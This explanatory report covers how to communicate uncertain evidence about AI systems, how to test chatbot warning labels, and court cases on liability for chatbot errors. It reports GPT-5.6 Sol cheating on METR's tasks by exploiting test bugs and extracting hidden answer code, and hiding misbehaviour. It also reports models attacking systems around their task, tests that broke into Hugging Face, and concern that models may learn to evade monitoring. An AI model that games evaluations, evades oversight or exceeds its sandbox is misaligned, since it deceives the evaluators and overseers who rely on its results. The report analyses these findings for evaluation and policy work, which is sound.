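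Because so few people finished, the researchers also ran an analysis they had not planned, which combined results from all five tasks in the trial. It estimated that a language model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Three summaries of these results could reach a regulator:

- Overstated: "Language models make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks."
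- Understated: "Language models do not help novices with laboratory tasks."
- Right: "Few novices finished the main tasks with mid-2025 language models (4 of 77) or without them (5 of 76); a later analysis suggests a modest benefit per task, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about a quarter to an increase of about 2.6 times."

The overstated version presents the middle of a wide range as an established fact. It also omits that the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, and that this analysis gives a probability of about 14% that the models make no difference or do harm. The understated version treats the trial as if it had ruled out a doubling of the odds, although the trial would probably have missed one.

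On one of the tasks, the difference between people with and without models narrowly missed significance among everyone who started the trial. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. The second result would make a stronger headline, but the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result is not surprising.

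A regulator can prevent some of these arguments by deciding before the trial how large an effect would matter. If she would act on any increase above 1.5 times, a report can call the models safe on this point only if the whole range lies below 1.5. A range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values well below and well above 1.5, so the report should say that the question is not settled. The models have also changed since the trial, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

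### When the result depends on the scoring rule

A larger sample would not resolve every doubt. In June 2026 the research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same attempts. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

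GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task does not allow. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how the testers count such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
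| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three as instructed, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave out the four cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so these results put the model's horizon below 20 hours under the first rule, at 20 hours under the second and above 20 hours under the third.

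Each rule suits a different reader. A company that wants work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about what the model could do might find the resulting figure too low, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success probably makes the figure too high for real work, which may not contain the same bugs. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

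The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A writer who reported only "over 270 hours" could have said the same test showed a huge advance.

METR published all three figures and still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That basis is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, partly because the other scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal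 oversight.

An uncertain measurement can still settle a decision. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, yet METR could still call the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. If both ends of a range would lead to the same decision, a narrower range isn't needed to make it.

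### What "cannot rule out" asserts

"We cannot rule out that the system is dangerous" describes the evidence so far without giving the probability of danger, which could be 2% or 90%. A council that has never tested its chatbot on housing allowance cannot rule out that the chatbot gets the deadline wrong. It still cannot rule this out after 1,000 correct answers, although the error rate is then probably below 0.3%. The phrase is useful only with an explanation of what prompted it, how likely the danger seems, and what evidence would rule the danger out.

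OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows the phrase in use. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them
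- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI gave no probability, but its statement was still informative. The company had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Based on preliminary test results and expert assessments, it could no longer do the same for Astra.

Before it had finished testing, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

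On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, saying that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. One reason was Astra, and another was that other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a test.

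By 1 September the wording had changed from "may meet" to "meets", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the matter. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

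Testers who "cannot rule out" a capability can settle the question more easily if the model has it, because they need only a convincing demonstration. To show that the model lacks it, they have to try every reasonable way of getting the model to succeed. OpenAI had to use judgement even in the easier case, because its rule refers to "many" protected systems and experts can attack only a few.

OpenAI released Astra despite the finding because it decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. That decision depended on new evidence about the safeguards, which also left some questions open. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, so OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the rest. In another test, Astra never tried to attack the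 systems around its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to 56% of the time. Like any error-free result, Astra's means little without the number of trials.

In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) covered a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI also classes this version as Critical and is at first limiting it to selected, approved customers. The model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. This makes the August warning look more justified, but because the new version had extra training, its results don't show exactly what Astra could do in August.

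### False reassurance, false alarm and the evidence dilemma

On 7 August OpenAI could have been wrong in two ways. The table sets out what was at stake.

| | Astra is Critical | Astra is not Critical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows down and adds safeguards | Delay, with protection in place | False alarm: delay and expense for little benefit |
| OpenAI carries on as before | False reassurance: attackers, or the model itself, could break into protected systems | No delay and no harm |

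A false alarm can waste computing power and delay legitimate work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security. While defenders wait for a model that could find flaws like those in Firefox, anyone else who finds those flaws can exploit them.

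The threshold rule for a patient's score also applies here. If false reassurance would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, OpenAI should act once the probability that Astra is Critical exceeds 5%. A board that hears only "cannot rule out" can't apply this rule, because the phrase is compatible with probabilities both above and below 5%.

A false alarm mostly hurts the company that raises it, while much of the harm from false reassurance would fall on outsiders, so the company has a reason to reassure. It may also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, since warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence as well as the company's conclusion.

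The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that decision-makers can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough evidence is also risky. AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds would have needed about four times as many people, and developers would probably have replaced the models before the results came out.

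Temporary measures can ease the dilemma, particularly if they leave time for more tests. OpenAI settled its question about Astra in 25 days, and could have lifted the restrictions if the answer had been the opposite. But it controlled both the model and the tests. A regulator with less access may have to choose measures that will still make sense if the answer takes a year.

A drop in observed misbehaviour can be ambiguous evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having noticed and reported it. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether models were behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better.

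### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and journalists often leave uncertainty out of their reports for fear of losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this fear. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

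In an experiment that included figures on tigers and global temperature, trust in the figures averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal statement of uncertainty. Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal statement lowered that trust by 0.21 standard deviations.

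In the fifth experiment, readers of the BBC News website saw a live article on unemployment that gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range recognised that the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" alone did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed, so it is not enough to warn readers.

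A reader who had assumed the unemployment figure was exact should trust it a little less after seeing the range. The verbal statement may reduce trust more because it gives no limit for the error, so readers can imagine a much larger error than the evidence supports.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, how uncertain people thought the number was did not change significantly. Readers may notice that a range exists without judging its size, which is a problem when the range is very wide. A report on the laboratory trial should therefore explain "0.74 to 2.62" in words, as "the models could reduce success somewhat or more than double it".

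Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, even for forecasts of deaths.

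The two teams share members, but a wider review reached a similar conclusion. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 had found none. The effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (by 0.12).

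Researchers disagree about whether people's existing opinions change these effects. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence supports what readers already believe. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people for and against immigration reacted similarly to uncertainty.

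These studies mostly asked people about trust rather than observing their decisions, and the statistics in van der Bles's and Kerr's experiments were not about AI. Still, the studies give a provider little reason to hide a range and good reason to avoid "results may vary" when it could print the numbers.

### The parts of a sound report

A report on unsettled evidence needs six parts. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol covers nearly all of them, though not under these names.

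| Part | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond the state of the art |
| Range | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating |
| Quality of the evidence | None of the three figures is robust; the finding relies on other scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend |
| What was not tested | The tests focused on what the model can do, not on whether it behaves as intended |
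| What would change the conclusion | Much less visible misbehaviour in future models could raise concern about hidden misbehaviour |
| What to do meanwhile | Make sure that models are not learning to evade monitoring |

The last part is the least detailed because METR does not say who should do this or by when. An executive who reads only one part will probably look for the recommendation, so it should include an action and the person who should take it.

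The council's staff could write such a report after comparing two versions of their chatbot in Polish. The figures are invented.

> Version 3.3 got 20 of 200 Polish questions wrong (10%), and version 3.2 got 30 of 200 wrong (15%). Version 3.3's true error rate could be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower than version 3.2's to 1 point higher. We drew the questions at random from residents' emails, and two clerks graded the answers without knowing which version had written them. We did not test questions about appeals. A test of 700 questions per version would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If that test shows that version 3.3 is worse, we will return to version 3.2. Until then, the web team should use version 3.3, and the Polish-speaking clerk should keep checking every deadline.

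The difference is not statistically significant, but the council can still switch to version 3.3, because switching back is easy and the new version is unlikely to be much worse. The report separates that decision from the claim that version 3.3 is better, which the test has not established.

For the public, the staff can shorten this to "The new version got 20 of 200 Polish questions wrong and the old one 30; the gap may be due to chance, so please keep checking deadlines." The sentence a press office would probably prefer, "The new version is more accurate in Polish", overstates what the test found.

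## Testing the label, keeping it current and answering for errors

The council's staff have tested the chatbot but not the warning beside it, so they don't know whether the Polish warning about last year's deadlines makes anyone check a date. They can find out with an experiment before the launch and learn more from the chatbot's logs afterwards.

### A test before release

Staff recruit Polish-speaking residents and use a computer to assign them at random to see the warning or not. If participants chose for themselves, the careful ones might opt for the warning, and their care would look like its effect. Everybody then does the same realistic task, such as filling in a claim for housing allowance with the chatbot's help and the council's website open in another tab. Staff write the chatbot's answers in advance, so they know which are wrong. Afterwards, they give every participant the correct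 deadlines.

Most experiments on such warnings record only the final decision. Blanchard and colleagues found that few studies measure skepticism itself, so researchers usually infer it from a change in reliance. The council should instead measure each step from doubt to decision separately, as they recommend, and also find out whether people noticed the warning at all:

- Noticing: participants pick the warning they saw from a list of four.
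- Skepticism: they rate how likely they thought each answer was to be wrong.
- Attempted checks: the website's log records whether they opened the benefits page.
- Successful checks: they report which date they found there.
- Final decision: staff read the date on the claim form.

Staff should wait until the form is complete to ask the questions about noticing and doubt. A question such as "How sure are you of this deadline?" is itself a warning, and asking it earlier would make the group without a label behave like the group with one.

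Suppose 100 people in each group received a wrong deadline. The results below are invented.

| What participants did | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the warning afterwards | – | 60 |
| Doubted the deadline | 15 | 45 |
| Opened the benefits page | 10 | 30 |
| Found the right date there | 8 | 12 |
| Wrote the right date on the form | 7 | 11 |

The warning tripled the number of people who opened the page, but 18 of those 30 people couldn't find the date on it. Staff who saw only the last row would conclude that the warning hardly works, and they would probably rewrite it. Staff should keep the warning and move the date to the top of the page.

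The early measures also need fewer participants. A test with about 60 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share who visit the page. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 11% in the share who get the right date, a test needs about 800 people per group. A small test can therefore show whether people try to check the date, but not whether they get it right.

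### Right answers that people reject

Participants also need to see right answers, because a label can make people reject those too. In another invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and people accept 90% of each kind without a warning. A general warning lowers acceptance of both kinds by 15 percentage points. A targeted warning lowers it by 5 points for right answers and 50 points for wrong ones.

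| | No warning | General warning | Targeted warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 15 | 8 |

The general warning stops people from accepting 3 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Reporting that "reliance fell from 90% to 75%" would make this sound like a success. The targeted warning stops people from accepting 10 wrong answers and 4 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, and there are four right answers for every wrong one, a label does more good than harm only when the acceptance rate for wrong answers falls more than four times as far as the rate for right ones.

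The two errors seldom do equal harm. If accepting a wrong deadline does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, even the general warning does slightly more good than harm (3 × 5 = 15 against 12). The harm of rejecting a right answer depends on what the resident does next. If she confirms the date on the benefits page, she loses a minute, but if she gives up on the claim, she may lose the allowance. Staff should record which she does.

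### What people's actions reveal

Opening a page is one behavioural sign that someone is checking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance among 77 people from two universities (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*). Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged.

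The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's material on the article and 20 in its travel advice, then counted how many remained in each participant's work. For the survival items, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers examined which groups were associated with high or low over-reliance.

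In the travel task, people who over-relied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those who over-relied only a little did so one to three times, and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They tended to read the task carefully at the start. In the survival task, people who over-relied kept switching back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its answer and then ranked the items on their own.

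Nine people paused and typed follow-up questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet still ended up with its wrong ranking. Someone who only counted questions would mistake this for care. These people were skeptical, but they took their doubts back to the same chatbot. A label that says "check this answer" should therefore name somewhere other than the system itself to check it.

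The link between copying and over-reliance results partly from how over-reliance was scored. People who paste more of the chatbot's text will carry over more of the planted errors, while someone who writes a very short itinerary will carry over few even if she believed everything she read. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so some of the copying may reflect haste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the time pressure and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

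The council shouldn't treat a resident as careless for pasting a paragraph, since the paragraph may be right. Comparing groups is safer. If people shown the warning paste as much and edit as little as people who aren't, the warning probably hasn't changed how they work. Liu and colleagues also suggest showing a label only when someone needs it, by highlighting names and numbers as a user pastes them, but they haven't tested this.

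### Testing after release

Participants in an experiment know they are being watched, so staff should test the warning again in normal use. For the first two months, the chatbot could show it in a random half of Polish conversations. Staff would compare how often residents in each half open the benefits page. Where staff can link a conversation to a claim, they would also compare how often the claim arrives late. If the first test already gave good evidence that the warning prevents missed deadlines, withholding it would be hard to justify, so staff can compare two wordings instead.

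This requires records. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) points out that a warning doesn't record whether anybody checked the answer. It advises organisations to keep logs they can review and to let people take consequential questions to a human. Those that can't should narrow what the chatbot covers or pause its expansion. Questions about benefits are personal, so the council should log page visits and the chatbot's answers without names wherever it can.

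Complaints are no substitute for logs, because a resident who never notices an error doesn't complain about it.

### When to revise the label

Staff should test the chatbot again and revise its label after any of these events:

- **A new model version.** The contract should oblige the supplier to announce updates, including those it considers minor.
- **New users.** If the council merges with a neighbouring district, residents will ask about schemes that were not in the test.
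- **A change in the error rate.** Staff can detect this only by grading answers regularly.
- **A reported incident.** One wrong answer may be the visible part of a larger problem.

Staff need a rule for telling a real change in the error rate from chance. Suppose the label gives a rate of 5% and a clerk grades 200 randomly chosen answers every month. She should find about 10 errors, and staff agree to retest the system whenever she finds 18 or more. If the true rate is still 5%, this happens in about 1.2% of months, or once in seven years. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the probability that she finds at least 18 is about 70% in the first month and more than 90% within two months. A rise to 7% triggers a retest in only one month out of six, so staff should also add up several months' results.

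An incident at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, shows why errors need to be corrected quickly. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 Cursor's support bot gave a developer a made-up rule that each subscription worked on only one device. A co-founder corrected the error on Reddit, but the false rule had already spread there and on another forum.

An organisation may have to investigate a chatbot's error and find out whether it affected other users, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes legal articles. If a resident reports a wrong deadline, staff should correct it for that resident, then search the logs for everyone else who received the same date and contact them if they can.

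An outdated warning can also leave people unprepared if the error comes back. Suppose staff correct the old benefits pages, and the share of wrong deadlines in Polish answers falls from 35% to 2%, but the warning stays. An adviser at a local charity who checks 20 deadlines has about a two-in-three chance of finding no errors (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If she finds none, she will reasonably stop checking, and may miss the error if the deadlines change in April and the chatbot gives old dates again. Staff can prevent this by giving every targeted warning an expiry date, after which it disappears unless a new test supports it.

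### Customers who relied on a wrong answer

Even a current, well-tested label will not prevent every error, and someone has to bear the loss when one occurs. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a refund.

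In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why the page the chatbot linked to deserved more trust than the chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

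The decision is one reason Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclosure gives much legal protection. It supports their view only indirectly, because it mentions no warning on the chatbot, and Air Canada relied on a correct page elsewhere rather than on a label. The council's warning would give residents the reason Rivers found missing, since it states that the chatbot's dates may be old and that the benefits page has the right ones. Whether that would have changed his decision is unknown.

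The Mondaq commentary, written for American companies, adds that *Moffatt* does not bind courts in the United States. The commentary treats a disclaimer as one of several facts that help decide whether a customer's reliance was reasonable. A general warning may count for less if the company puts the chatbot inside a customer's account, lets it answer without caveats, and makes human help hard to reach.

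A Chinese court gave more weight to warnings. A user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It described a campus that did not exist, then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim against the developer in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, or in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*. The court found that the promise did not bind the company, and that the developer had met its duty of care by using common methods to improve accuracy and by reminding users that answers might be wrong.

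Under the Hangzhou ruling, a provider must warn users clearly, with stronger alerts on subjects such as health and law, but it doesn't have to guarantee accuracy. The news site Sixth Tone reports that users must also prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. The outcome differs from *Moffatt* partly because Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own rules and a customer lost a definite sum, whereas Liang had asked a general chatbot about a university its provider didn't run.

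Neither case involved an injury. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His lawsuit could test how much a warning counts when the alleged harm is much more serious.

### People the answer is about

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the chatbot and so never saw its warning. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit about gun rights. The summary included a false claim that the complaint accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company.

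*AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. The warnings mattered to the first ground. The judge wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, in a passage quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

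This is the clearest case here of a warning helping a provider in an American court, but the facts were unusually favourable. Riehl knew the tool's limits and admitted that he had not believed the output, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes. OpenAI would also have won on either of the other two grounds alone. Tedone doubts that, once people trust these systems more, courts will still assume a warned reader takes nothing as fact. The experiments on warnings support her doubt, since many people who saw a warning still followed wrong advice.

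German courts have been less receptive. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), whose summary is marked as AI-generated. A Munich court followed on 28 May 2026 with a more detailed ruling on the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results.

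Two related publishing companies complained that a Google search overview associated them with scams and subscription traps and mixed in information about unrelated firms. The overview appeared for a search that combined a company name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. According to the regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. A similar overview was still appearing eight days later.

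Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The German broadcaster DW reports that the court rejected this because the overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. In its written reasons, summarised in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court added that the overviews use their own words and contain claims found in no source. Treating them as ordinary search results would leave the victims of such claims with no legal remedy.

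The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. The order is also an interim one, as Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains, and Google plans to appeal, according to Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*

The two approaches conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Georgia court asked what one well-informed journalist had understood, while the Munich court considered a page that anybody searching for the publishers could see. A provider should therefore expect a warning to help least when an answer is public and names someone, and it needs a working complaints address for those answers.

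### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts tend to hold professionals responsible for the false answers they pass on. The sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* were an early example. Blanchard and colleagues describe two later Canadian cases. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a lawyer in a child custody dispute had cited cases that ChatGPT invented, and a British Columbia court ordered her to pay costs and audit all her files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why the court should not find her in contempt. The courts treated these errors as failures by the lawyers to do their job of verifying, not as excusable faults in a tool.

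The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the public database that listed 1,434 cases involving hallucinations by 14 May 2026. This shows that awareness of the problem has not ended it, but we can't calculate an error rate from the number of cases. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and there is no count of lawyers who saw a warning, checked their citations and removed the false ones.

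### Advertising and small print

Providers sometimes warn against the uses they advertise. In April 2026, the press reported that Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant described it as "for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft also promotes Copilot for everyday work. An employee who uses it to summarise a contract has probably never read that warning.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Google liable for hallucinations* that companies can't promote their systems as brilliant and then blame users for believing them. He also calls the technology deceptive, which is too sweeping for a provider that publishes its error rates and advertises accordingly. His first argument does apply to a provider whose advertisements contradict its warnings.

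American regulators have acted against companies over how they advertise AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against allegedly deceptive claims about AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite two FTC cases. DoNotPay had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence, and had to pay $193,000. Evolv, which reached a settlement, had sold an AI security scanner as a weapons detector. The scanner had failed to detect handguns, and the company had removed negative findings from a report it commissioned.

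Evolv's customers needed those findings to decide where to rely on the scanner. Whoever writes a label should therefore check it against the sales material before publication. If the label says nobody has tested the chatbot on appeals, the brochure should not promise "answers to all your benefits questions".

### Whether warnings put the burden on the wrong people

Defenders of warnings can point out that providers can't make a general chatbot right every time and seldom know what a user will do with an answer. The user knows, and can check the answers that matter to her. If providers had to pay for every error, they might refuse many questions they now answer well. The Hangzhou court's rule reflects this view, and so does part of the Georgia ruling. As Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the Georgia court refused to hold a company liable for every hallucination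 merely because its model sometimes hallucinates.

By contrast, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling as the accountability the public needs. A provider profits from the system, sees its errors across many users and can change it, while each user sees only her own answers. The provider can also spread the cost of mistakes, whereas a resident who misses a deadline bears the whole loss herself. PYMNTS reports that since May 2025 businesses have been able to buy insurance through Lloyd's of London against claims from people harmed by an underperforming AI product.

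One way to divide the work is to assign each error to whoever can prevent it with the least effort. Suppose 15,000 of the chatbot's answers each year contain a deadline, and a resident needs two minutes to check one. If everyone obeys the warning, residents spend 500 hours a year on checks. Staff could correct the old pages in perhaps 20 hours. A warning is a reasonable stopgap while they do that, but it would be unfair to use it instead of correcting the pages.

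Other errors are easier for the resident to catch than for the council. If the chatbot wrongly assumes that she lives alone, she can see the mistake at once. A notice such as "This answer assumes you live alone" lets her check the answer against something only she knows.
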